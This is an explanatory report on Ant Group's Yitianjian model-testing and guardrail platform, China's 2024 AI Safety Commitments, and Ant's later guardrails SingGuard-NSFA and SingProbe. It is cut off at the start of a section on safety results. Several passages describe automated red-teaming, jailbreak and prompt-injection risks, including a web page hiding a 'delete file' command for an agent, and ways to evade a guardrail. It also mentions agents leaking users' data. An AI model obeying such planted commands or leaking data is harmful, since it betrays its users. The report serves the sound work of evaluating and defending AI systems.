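# Ant Group's Yitianjian platform and its pledge to test AI models for safety

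## The testing pledge and Ant Group's account of keeping it

Yitianjian (蚁天鉴, sometimes "Ant Tianjian" in English) is a platform that the Chinese company Ant Group built to test large AI models for safety problems and to screen their inputs and outputs during use. In December 2024, Ant and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, six voluntary promises about how they develop and run AI. The second is to test models before releasing or updating them. Ant already had Yitianjian when it signed, so the platform is the natural evidence for the company to cite that it keeps this promise.

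Ant started in payments and now also builds large AI models. It dates its origin to 2004 and launched Alipay, which made paying by QR code an everyday habit in China, according to China Daily's *Winner of Social Contribution under the 2024 World Internet Conference* (2025), an award profile that reads much like the company's own publicity. Ant spent a record 35 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than a tenth of its revenue. The Standard's *Ant Group logs record 35 billion yuan in R&D in 2025* (2026) lists foundation language models, AI payment services and AI health services among the main uses of the money. Ant's health app, AQ, had more than 100 million users by February 2026.

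### The bodies behind the pledge

The commitments carry the name of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, did most of the work. According to its 2026 report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT drafted the commitments and published them through AIIA. CAICT also serves as AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. It collects the companies' accounts of how they keep the commitments and reports on the results.

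The ministry's involvement gives a voluntary pledge more weight than it might have elsewhere. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) describes how AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. These later became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The commitments a company makes by signing an AIIA document may therefore become legal duties later. That is a guess from past cases, and nobody has announced a plan to turn these particular commitments into law.

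*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, dates the signing to 24 December 2024. The first signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile. Ant signed under its legal name, Ant Technology Group Co., Ltd.

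### What the companies promised

The full text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), fits on about a page. In short, the companies promise the following:

- Commitment I: appoint a leader and specialist teams for AI safety, set risk baselines, and manage risk from development through to deployment.
- Commitment II: test models for safety and security before releasing or updating them.
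- Commitment III: protect training data and operational data, including against data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in what a model learns from) and leaks of private information.
- Commitment IV: monitor the software and hardware that AI systems run on, test them for vulnerabilities, and have an emergency procedure ready.
- Commitment V: disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it applies, and what its limits and risks are.
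- Commitment VI: research the risks of newer uses of AI, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

Under Commitment II, the testing commitment, the testers are to be "dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts". Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, for instance by disguising a harmful request as an innocent one. In the slightly different Chinese wording, a professional simulation-testing team carries out red-team tests, which sounds more like one team staging attacks than two separate kinds of specialist.

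Under Commitment II, companies must test a model before releasing or updating it. Only the Yijian (蚁鉴) half of Yitianjian bears directly on this commitment, because it tests models. The other half, Tianjian (天鉴), is a guardrail that filters and blocks risky inputs and outputs once a model is in use. It may do a lot for safety, but running it does not count as testing a model before release. It fits better under Commitment III, where companies promise to prevent unauthorised outputs.

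In testing large models, the companies also promise to give priority to the safety and reliability of a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Ant has large businesses in finance and healthcare. The promise covers more than banned content. A model that misreads a question about a drug dose can be unreliable without producing anything banned, and a company that takes Commitment II literally would want to catch that too.

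### What the text leaves out

The testing commitment contains no thresholds. Under Commitment I, each company sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and nothing in Commitment II ties a release to a test result. On a literal reading, a company could test a model, get poor results, release it anyway and still keep the testing promise. The term "update" is also undefined, which is a gap for companies that often change their live models.

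The pledge does not require companies to publish test results. The closest provision is Commitment V, in which companies promise to disclose their governance measures and describe a model's capabilities and limitations. But a company can describe those limitations in a service agreement without releasing a score, a test set or a list of failures.

The pledge includes no role for outside testers. The experts in Commitment II can all be the company's own staff, and Commitment I places risk assessment "within the enterprise". The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the preamble, but the pledge sets out no procedure for exercising it. It also includes no penalties, and Concordia AI likewise notes the lack of binding enforcement. Ant can therefore keep the pledge easily, and outsiders would find it hard to show a breach.

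Some of these gaps are common to voluntary pledges, but leaving out thresholds was more of a choice. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two share specific promises and sometimes identical language. The Chinese text goes further on data security and infrastructure and has a line on open-source releases, but it has no equivalent of the red lines. Singer tentatively suggests that Beijing wants AI to lift the economy and did not want to appear to be overregulating again after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

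### How companies report on their promises

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. According to Concordia AI, CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how those companies assess dangerous capabilities, and encouraged signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk. It aimed to compile good practice for the industry.

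In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts 22 signatories and says that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. A public website shows 43 practices, on subjects including team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that summer's World AI Conference, lists the five companies that had joined the original 17 as Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE.

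The 43 practices are fewer than half of the 108 there would be if each of the 18 companies had posted one for each of the six commitments. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices and found them "relatively generic", with little detail on what individual companies do. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that most signatories answered CAICT, but much weaker evidence of how any one of them tests its models.

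### The July 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, released an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. They released it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

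The first five commitments did not change, so the testing promise is the same in both versions. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to guard against that abuse in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents and embodied AI, and the drafters did not define which frontier risks they meant. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and controlling risks.

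CAICT also said in its announcement, which the security news site Secrss (2025) republished, that it would work with the signatory companies to put the Framework into practice through disclosure, testing and verification. Disclosure had already begun. Six months later, in its January 2026 report, CAICT still described tests of whether company disclosures were true as a future step.

It is not entirely clear which companies, if any, signed the Framework as a separate document. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek and some other key players were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A commenter replied beneath the article that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek had disclosed its practices in July. The Framework's wording partly supports the commenter, since it describes the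 association's members, not a list of companies, as launching it. The dispute matters little for Ant, which signed the December 2024 text, because Commitment II reads the same in both documents.

### What Ant itself has said

Records show that Ant signed the commitments, but it is an inference that Ant uses Yitianjian to keep the one on testing. No known statement by Ant mentions both the platform and the commitments.

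Such a statement may exist. Ant could have written one when CAICT asked for implementation details, and it was probably among the 18 companies that provided them. Even if those 18 included all five newer signatories, the other 13 came from the original 17. But CAICT's report does not name the 18, and Ant's answer, if it gave one, may not have mentioned Yitianjian.

CAICT's report does mention Ant's safety work in three places. Ant researchers worked with Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University on a way to find polluted entries in a model's vocabulary, so that developers can clean their training data. Ant's technology arm, Ant Digital, offers a detector for AI face-swapping in finance, with a stated accuracy of 98% or more on several test sets. Ant also put what CAICT calls a "safety fence" around its AI assistant, Zhixiaobao, using tools that recognise a user's intent, analyse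 emotion and sort conversations by topic.

CAICT does not mention Yitianjian in any of these passages, and none of them concerns testing a model before release. The Zhixiaobao example comes closest to the platform, but it is a guardrail for a model in use. CAICT names no Chinese company in the report's discussion of red teaming, so Ant's absence there means little. The examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and other foreign groups.

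Ant has also worked with CAICT directly. Two days after the Framework came out, CAICT launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models at the same conference. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists Ant as a partner, along with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the British Standards Institution. The two organisations were clearly in contact about model safety that summer, which makes it more likely that Ant told CAICT something about its testing but doesn't show what.

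Two more recent reports on Ant's AI security work, both from the business news site Caijing (财经网), mention neither Yitianjian nor the commitments. *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026) covers a conversation with reporters in Shanghai in September 2026, in which Chen Liang, chief technology officer of Ant's security division, discussed AI agents that make payments for people. Chen argued that trust has to come before commercial use at scale, and that no single company can build the necessary safety infrastructure alone. *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) covers the release, four days later, of SingProbe, an open-source guardrail for large models from Ant's AI security lab.

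This silence is weak evidence. Both occasions were about newer products, and a company has little reason to bring up a 2024 pledge when it is launching something else. The inference is reasonable, since Ant promised to test its models and owns a platform for doing so. But it assumes that Ant runs Yijian on its own models before each release or update, and that Ant regards those runs as its way of keeping Commitment II. Ant has not publicly confirmed either assumption.

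## How Yitianjian tests and guards large models

Ant launched the first version of Yijian, the testing half of Yitianjian, in September 2022, more than two years before it signed the commitments. By April 2024 it was presenting Yijian and Tianjian as one product. Almost everything known about how they work comes from Ant, much of it from the company's technical blog, AntTech, which the website BestHub republishes in condensed English. The exact wording may therefore not be Ant's.

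### From Yijian to Yitianjian

Ant, CAICT and Tsinghua University launched Yijian at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 1 September 2022 according to BestHub. Ant Group said in its press release that developers could test their models for robustness, and that other kinds of test would follow. A robust model keeps working when its inputs are noisy or have been tampered with, or when real-world conditions drift away from its training data. According to AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications*, Ant had built a scoring system for robustness, and the platform could handle text, images, tables and sequences. This first version, launched three months before ChatGPT, did not test chatbots.

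If Ant cites Yijian when it explains how it keeps the testing commitment, CAICT will be reading about a tool it helped launch.

Tianjian began as a separate system for moderating content on online platforms. It screened text, images, audio and video, and CAICT gave it five stars in a 2022 evaluation of such services, according to BestHub's *Ant Security's Tianjian Content Risk Control System Receives Five‑Star Rating*. The guardrail for large models has the same name and does a similar job, so it probably grew out of the older system.

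On 7 July 2023, Ant and Tsinghua released Yijian 2.0, which tests generative models. A launch report from the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023), lists three free tools for developers. One tests the safety of generated content, and another tests robustness. The third rates how well a system's explanations account for its answers, using more than 20 indicators in seven areas, such as completeness and accuracy.

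Wang Weiqiang, chief scientist of Ant's security lab, presented the combined platform at a conference in Guangzhou on 19 December. AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang’s Speech on Large‑Model Security* describes it as "now publicly available" but gives no year. It was almost certainly 2023, because Yijian 2.0 came out that July and Ant was using the combined name by April 2024. Ant promoted Yitianjian that month at a United Nations meeting in Geneva as the industry's first integrated security product for large language models, according to AntTech's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*.

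Two white papers followed in 2024. Ant, Tsinghua, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others wrote one together and released it on 5 July. It presents Yitianjian as Ant's in-house solution, although Tsinghua had co-launched both versions of Yijian. It also says that more than 20 outside institutions in finance, healthcare and government had adopted the platform. One of them, Shanghai First People's Hospital, uses it to keep generated medical content safe and up to professional standards, according to AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*.

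Ant wrote the other white paper with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It reviews the risks of nearly 20 generative models and describes assessing a model either by measuring it against set metrics or by attacking it and observing the result. According to AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released*, the paper also describes three layers of protection around Zhixiaobao and names Yitianjian as the system behind them.

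That passage is the best published evidence that Ant uses the platform on its own products, and it gives the name that CAICT's account of the assistant's "safety fence" leaves out. It does not show that Ant ran Yijian before any particular release. Ant co-wrote both white papers, so neither counts as an outside check.

Every step up to July 2024 came before the pledge, so Ant did not build Yitianjian to satisfy it. Regulation is a more likely motive. China's interim rules on generative AI services already set safety requirements for providers, and AntTech mentions the rules in its post on the second white paper.

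### How Yijian tests a model

A developer first connects a model to Yijian through an API, a standard way for one program to send requests to another. Ant says this takes no coding.

A generative model then writes the test prompts. At the 2023 launch, Li Junkui, head of technology in Ant's security business group, said the system imitates criminal users and automatically produces very large test sets designed to draw bad answers from the model being tested. He compared it to a hacker who never sleeps. This approach has an advantage over a fixed exam because developers cannot simply train a model on the questions.

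Ant has said that Yijian generates tens of thousands of test samples a day. In a talk at the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum in China, its technical lead, Sun Bowen, cited more than a million test cases and dozens of methods for drawing out bad answers, according to AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*. These figures don't show how varied the tests are, since a generator can produce ten thousand rewordings of the same question, and Ant has not said how much the samples differ from one another.

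The tests cover three classes of risk: content, data and ethics. In his talk, Sun counted 199 sub-categories within them. The launch coverage gives only a rough figure of hundreds of risks and lists a few, including breaches of personal privacy, ideology, crime, and bias and discrimination. Ideology is presumably included because Chinese companies have to control political content as well as the harms a Western developer would test for.

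Yijian then has to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Neither 环球网 nor AntTech explains how it does this, which is the biggest gap in the public description. Reading 30,000 answers at half a minute each would take 250 hours, or the working day of about 31 people, so an automatic judge probably assesses most of them. Automatic judges make mistakes, and if one passes a harmful answer, the report will not include that failure. A developer would want to know how often the judge agrees with human experts, but Ant has not published a figure.

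Ant has helped to write a standard on the subject. The World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation registered in Geneva, published a method for testing the security of large language models at the April 2024 meeting, and Ant led the drafting. The method covers evaluation metrics, requirements for test data and the testing process, and it sorts attacks into four levels of strength:

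- L1: random attacks
- L2: blind-box attacks
- L3: black-box attacks
- L4: white-box attacks

A black-box attacker usually means one who can only send a model questions and read its answers, while a white-box attacker can also see its inner workings. Yijian accesses a model through an API, so its ordinary tests are presumably not white-box attacks. It would be natural for Yijian to follow the method, but AntTech does not say that it does.

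After the tests, Yijian produces a report to help developers improve the model. Ant has not published a sample, so it is unclear whether a report contains an overall score, a pass mark or only a list of weak points.

According to Sun, developers use the test suite to look for risks before deployment, then train the model further on examples based on the risks they find. After deployment, they reconstruct attacks that people have tried and use them to refine the defences. A model trained on material from its own test could do better in the next round without being much safer in general, unless the new prompts are different enough.

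### Testing agents

An AI agent uses tools and acts for its user, so its written answer is a poor guide to its safety. For example, an agent might send someone's private data to a stranger and then write a polite summary of a web page.

In September 2025, nine months after the pledge, Ant showed a version of Yitianjian with two new functions. One scans agents for security weaknesses, and the other checks connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. 环球网's *2025国家网络安全周在昆明开幕,蚂蚁集团gPass等多款安全可信AI技术亮相* (2025) lists both alongside detectors for forged documents and misuse of generated content, and a "zero-trust" defence for agents. Zero trust normally means checking every request, even one from inside the system. Neither Ant nor Huanqiu has explained how the scan works or what counts as a failure.

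Ant has described a different agent-testing platform, Agent3σ, in much more detail. It built Agent3σ with five Chinese universities, and AntTech's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* does not connect it to Yitianjian. Agent3σ sorts risks into seven types, including damage to the user's computer, data leaks, and unverified payments. Its tests run at three levels. The least resource-intensive level gives the agent fixed samples, the next uses a simulated setting with imitation web pages and emails, and the last lets the agent use real tools.

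The platform reports how often attacks succeed, how well the agent recognises or refuses risky tasks, and how often it completes normal ones. The last measure matters because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look very safe. In the first round of results, some models did adequately on fixed samples but noticeably worse once they had tools. AntTech names Claude Opus 4.6 as stable at all three levels but gives no scores. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that check only a model's answers, including those Ant described for Yijian in 2023, will miss problems in agents.

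### How Tianjian guards a model in use

Besides filtering content, Tianjian protects private information and applies ethical and legal rules. Wang said it is needed because a company that runs a model has to answer for what the model writes, whereas platforms used to moderate what their users wrote.

Ant divides the system into three defences. Fence defence checks what a user types for basic signs of risky intent. Scenario defence takes context into account, since the same sentence can carry different risks in a medical app and a general chat. Rapid defence lets Ant update its protection quickly when a new risk appears. AntTech describes each in about a line and does not name the models or rules behind them.

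Ant uses the safety knowledge base, a large store of material, to steer answers "toward positive values". Tianjian checks a user's question against it and against modules that deal with risky questions and their answers. This suggests that for some sensitive subjects the model draws on approved material, or even a prepared reply, so that the user receives an answer where a simpler filter would have refused. The answers therefore depend on the quality of the material, which can go out of date, and on what its writers take "positive values" to mean.

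It is unclear what Tianjian does with a request it flags. It could refuse, give the model extra guidance, swap in a prepared answer, or let the model respond and check the result. For SingProbe, Ant's newer guardrail, 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) lists three options for the application: raise an alert, stop the answer or generate a new one. Tianjian may offer similar choices, but Ant hasn't said whether it does, or how often Tianjian blocks harmless questions.

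Ant also tries to make the underlying models safer, separately from the Tianjian guardrail. It removes harmful material from training data and trains models on human and AI feedback about which answers are better. Wang presented these measures in the same speech.

### An illustration: a request for investment advice

The following example is invented, and Ant has not published one like it. Suppose somebody asks a financial assistant, "A friend says this fund will double my money in a year. Should I put all my savings in it?"

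Before release, Yijian might generate many versions of the question. The user could be retired in one, in a hurry in another, and insistent on a yes or no in a third. The model under test would answer every version, and a judge would fail any answer that promised the return or made up facts about the fund. The report might then show that the model is careful when the question is neutral but fails when the user is impatient, and the developers could train it on more examples with impatient users.

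Bad financial advice is hard to place among content, data and ethics, since it is neither illegal content nor a privacy leak. Ant describes consistency checks and "financial value alignment" for Zhixiaobao, so it has clearly thought about the problem, but it has not said whether any of the 199 sub-categories covers it.

Once the assistant is live, Tianjian takes over. The fence defence would probably find no bad intent in the question. The scenario defence might still treat it as sensitive, because the user is about to risk all their savings based on the answer. The knowledge base could supply the points that no fund can guarantee such a return and that putting everything into one investment is dangerous. If the model promised a profit anyway, a check on the output could stop the answer. If a scam involving this fund were spreading that week, the rapid defence would be the place to add a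 warning.

### The published performance figures

Ant's figures for Yijian show the amount of testing but not the share of unsafe answers that Yijian catches. Other figures for the platform and related products have similar limits.

| Figure | What it measures | Test set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dozens of times" better computing performance | The attack engine in the first Yijian | None given, and no baseline | Ant Group |
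| Billions of risk samples a day | How much material Ant's data-cleaning system can screen | None given | AntTech |
| Up to 500,000 concurrent attacks | The load that protection for GanFutong, a government-services assistant, can handle | None given | AntTech |
| 98% accuracy | Recognition of forged documents by Ant's consumer finance company | None given | 环球网 |

The 500,000 figure measures capacity, and a guardrail could handle 500,000 attacks at once and still let many of them through. The 98% figure does measure accuracy, but on fake documents rather than a language model's answers.

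Tianjian could be judged by the share of harmful requests it stops and the share of harmless ones it stops by mistake, both measured on a test set that other people could examine. Ant has published neither figure. AntTech says that cleaning the training data significantly reduced the raw model's "risk rate", but it gives no percentage.

### CAICT's rating of the media detector

The strongest score in Ant's publicity is for a different kind of product, a detector of AI-generated images, video and audio. AntTech's *Ant Group’s AIGC Security Detection System Earns Top Rating* reports that CAICT tested the detector and gave it the top rating, "Excellent", with an F1 score of 0.99. The evaluation followed a CAICT standard with more than 60 technical indicators, and the test material varied in ways such as image style, resolution, lighting and video length.

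F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are AI-generated, and recall is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. For a score of 0.99, neither can be lower than about 0.98. That is a very good result on CAICT's test set, but precision would fall on a platform where AI-generated items are rarer than in the test, even if the detector worked just as well.

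Ant's detector checks for inconsistencies in time, space and meaning, such as an object that changes shape between frames. To train and evaluate it, Ant makes its own fake media using nearly a hundred generation methods. The company says its short-video, live-streaming and community platforms call the detector more than ten million times a day.

The media detector identifies whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system, which is a different task from Yijian's or Tianjian's. A detector could score 0.99 at spotting fake videos even if the same company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. CAICT's rating is therefore good evidence that the media detector works, but it doesn't measure how well Yitianjian tests or guards language models.

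## What Ant Group has opened to the public

Ant has called Yijian and several newer safety tools "open", a word that can mean four things. A company can let outsiders use a testing service that runs on its own computers. It can publish test data so that others can repeat a test. It can release a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that others can run it. Or it can release source code so that others can see how the software works. Letting people use a service for free does not make it open source, because they can't inspect or reuse the software.

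The only access Ant has announced for Yijian is free use. A search found no public code, weights or test data for Yitianjian, and no working sign-up page for the free service. Ant has opened much more of the separate safety tools it released in 2026.

| Tool | Announced | Free hosted service | Test data | Model weights | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yijian, now part of Yitianjian | 2022 and 2023 | Announced, no sign-up page found | None found | None found | None found |
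| ClawAegis, a security plugin for agents | April 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced | Announced |
| SingGuard-NSFA, a guardrail for agents | July 2026 | None announced | 96,838 samples | Four sizes | On GitHub |
| SingProbe, a guardrail that runs inside a model | September 2026 | None announced | 210 samples | 29 models announced | On GitHub |

### Free access to the platform

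In the announcement that launched Yijian in 2022, Ant Group offered developers only the use of the testing platform. It also made a different product, the graph database TuGraph, open source on GitHub.

In July 2023, Ant declared Yijian 2.0 "fully open" (全面开放) to developers worldwide, according to 环球网. But developers used its free tools through an API, so the software stayed with Ant.

Free access is useful to a developer who has no red team. It could also help outsiders check Yijian itself. They could connect a dummy model that gives prepared answers, some harmful and some harmless. If Yijian's report listed each failure, they could count how many of the harmful answers it caught. But Ant could change or close the service at any time, and outsiders could not rerun an old version to compare results.

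Ant's lists of its open-source work omit the platform. In an article for the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, Ant Group (2025) named container software, cloud tools and its Ling language models. The article was mainly about infrastructure, so the omission means little. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data where Ant publishes as inclusionAI, provides better evidence. At the start of September 2026, the page for inclusionAI's *SingProbe* listed 36 collections, none of them named after Yijian or Yitianjian.

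### The 2025 initiative and the first agent tools

The Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models, which Ant joined as a partner in July 2025, asks the AI community to adopt four principles: setting safety standards, securing open-source infrastructure, encouraging responsible use and promoting inclusive international collaboration. City News Service mentions no code, data or deadlines, so Ant expressed public support by joining but did not open anything.

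Ant's GitHub account contains MCPScan, an open-source scanner for the tools that agents reach through MCP. As an example of the danger, BestHub's *How to Secure MCP Tools* describes an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden command, such as "delete file", and treats it as part of its task. Yitianjian gained its own check of MCP connections in September 2025, but it is unclear whether that check shares any code with MCPScan.

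In April 2026, Ant and Tsinghua University open-sourced ClawAegis, a security plugin for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source framework for AI agents. Ant Group (2026) said in a July press release that the plugin covers the whole life cycle of an OpenClaw agent. The press release gives no test results, so readers can't judge from it how many attacks ClawAegis would stop.

### SingGuard-NSFA

On 13 July 2026, Ant's AI Security Lab released SingGuard-NSFA, a guardrail that checks what people ask an agent to do and how the agent responds. NSFA stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". The model comes in sizes of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

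The download page for inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA* has all four sizes of the model and the test data. The model card for Ant Group's *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF*, a version of the second-smallest model, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use, change and redistribute the work, even commercially.

The guardrail covers 7 risk categories, which Ant's SingGuard team divides into 28 risks and 185 scenarios in its technical report, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). Five of the categories concern users' requests:

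- prompt injection and jailbreaks, where an attacker uses planted instructions or disguised wording to take control of an agent
- malicious code and cyberattacks
- theft of sensitive information
- dangerous operations and misuse of tools
- requests that waste computing resources

The other two concern responses that contain dangerous instructions or leak secrets such as passwords. The team deliberately left out pornography, violence and similar content, so SingGuard-NSFA overlaps only partly with the content, data and ethics risks that Yijian tests for.

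SingGuard-NSFA has two modes. In the slower mode, it writes out its reasoning, which helps people review incidents afterwards. In the faster mode, small classifiers attached to the model give a score in 45 to 57 milliseconds. A developer can cover a new risk by training one more classifier, without changing the main model. In the team's tests, going from 5 classifiers to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds.

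The test suite covers 133 languages and has 63,431 user queries, 29,972 agent responses and 3,435 queries adapted from five public collections. The team had seven AI models label each sample in the two larger sets and kept only the samples that at least four models gave the same label. Anyone who downloads the data can check the labels against the samples.

All four models had F1 scores of at least 94% on the two larger sets, 6 to 12 points above the strongest competing guardrail. These sets probably favour SingGuard-NSFA, because the team made them with much the same process as the training data. The team reduced this advantage by using different prompt templates and removing near-duplicates.

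The smaller set is a tougher test because other researchers wrote the original samples. The largest model scored 91.29% on it, which is good but less impressive than it first looks. About two-thirds of the samples are risky, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 81%. The set was also expanded by machine translation from only 562 English samples.

SingGuard-NSFA checks one piece of text at a time, so an attacker could get past it by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The team puts such attacks outside the guardrail's scope. By the team's count, the guardrail covers 8 of the 17 threats to AI agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

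Ant Group said in the July press release that "these advancements" were already in use in Alipay AI Pay and the health app AQ. The phrase could refer to SingGuard-NSFA or to the lab's work more broadly.

In Chinese coverage of the launch, Hu Naying, a safety governance official at CAICT, said that AI safety was expanding from reviewing content to controlling behaviour and systems. Hu did not assess the guardrail.

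The lab has also open-sourced SingGuard, a related guardrail for text and images. An operator can give it new rules in ordinary language without retraining. In a test where the rules changed, its slower version averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B, according to *SingGuard* (2026).

### SingProbe

SingProbe, a guardrail the lab announced on 16 September 2026, reads signals from inside the model that is writing the answer, whereas most guardrails are separate models that read the conversation.

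A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. SingProbe feeds the hidden states from three layers, one each in the early, middle and late parts of the model, to a small classifier. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant's Sing Team describes ten scores that the classifier updates after every token. Eight describe the user's intent, one estimates whether the answer is unsafe, and the last estimates whether the model is making things up.

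The scores can therefore rise partway through an answer. If a model began with harmless background on a chemical and then moved on to instructions for making a poison, an application could stop the answer before it was finished.

Training such a probe is difficult because most safety datasets label only the complete answer. If the label is "unsafe", a simple training method treats even the harmless opening as dangerous. The Sing Team's method gives more weight to the tokens that already look risky to the probe:

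weight of token t = softmax(β × p_t / T)

β = standard deviation of p / τ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here p_t is the predicted risk at token t, and T and τ are fixed settings. Softmax turns the values into weights that add up to 1. Early in training, the predictions are all similar, so β is close to zero and every token gets about the same weight. As the probe learns to tell tokens apart, β rises and the risky tokens get more weight. This keeps the probe's inaccurate early predictions from skewing the weights.

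SingProbe needs little extra computation because it uses hidden states the model has already produced. The team measured less than 0.5% overhead during text generation. According to 智东西, it did so in the production environment of Ling-3.0-flash, one of Ant's own models.

The lab announced probes for 29 open models, from families including Ling, Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. On 1 September, two weeks before the announcement, inclusionAI had posted probes for only two of them, Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.0-tiny. It may have added the rest in between. Outsiders can run the probes through SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for serving models. They cannot attach one to a closed model they reach only through an API, because they cannot access its hidden states.

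The Ling-3.0-flash version averaged an F1 of 0.873 on eight tests of whether an answer was safe, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guardrail tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. False alarms were rare, at 0.01% of answers across five sets of mostly harmless questions. But those sets consist largely of mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions, which are less likely to trigger a guardrail than harmless questions that sound dangerous.

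The team also made a test set, SingStreamBench, to measure whether a guardrail reacts at the right moment. An AI model read each answer sentence by sentence and marked where it first became unsafe. People then checked the 210 samples in the public version. The team also built a larger version with 2,428 samples. Some samples put a long, safe introduction before the harmful part. Others pair a dangerous question with a proper refusal, and a guardrail that reacts only to the question will fail on these.

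The team scored each guardrail by estimating how often it would rate a random unsafe token as riskier than a random safe one. Averaged over both versions of SingStreamBench and an older test set, the score was 94.81% for SingProbe, 94.78% for the team's reproduction of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, and 89.88% for the best version of Qwen3Guard. Reading hidden states therefore seems to help a good deal, but Ant's training method is almost no better than Anthropic's on this measure.

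In a medical experiment, SingProbe-Med intervened only when risk signals rose. It corrected about 25% of the answers that Ant's medical model had got wrong, according to 智东西, which gives no figure for correct answers that the intervention made wrong.

### How the new tools relate to Yitianjian

Ant presents the 2026 tools as products of its AI Security Lab. Neither its July press release nor the report on SingProbe in 智东西 mentions Yitianjian. SingGuard-NSFA and SingProbe do similar work to Tianjian, the platform's guardrail, and may well share some technology with it. Without confirmation, it is safer to treat them as separate products.

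The closest hint of Yijian in the new material is a "jailbreak model" that the Sing Team used to write harmful prompts for SingProbe's training data. Yijian also uses a generative model to write attacks, but the team does not identify the jailbreak model as part of Yijian. As of 1 September, the SingProbe collection did not include the jailbreak model.

The new test sets measure guardrails, but an outsider could adapt them to test one of Ant's language models. For example, a researcher could download Ling-3.0-flash, send it the 29,474 risky requests in the SingGuard-NSFA query set and count how often it complied. This would be an independent test of the model, but it would not show which tests Ant ran before releasing it, what they found, or whether Ant fixed any problems.

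## Whether the platform meets the pledge, and what outsiders say

The strongest evidence that Ant keeps its testing commitment would be safety results for its own language models, published with each release. The clearest known example is from March 2025, about three months after Ant signed the pledge. Ant's publications about its later models mostly cover their capabilities.

### Safety results for Ling and Ring

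Ling is Ant's main family of language models. Ring models share the same base but reason at length before they answer.

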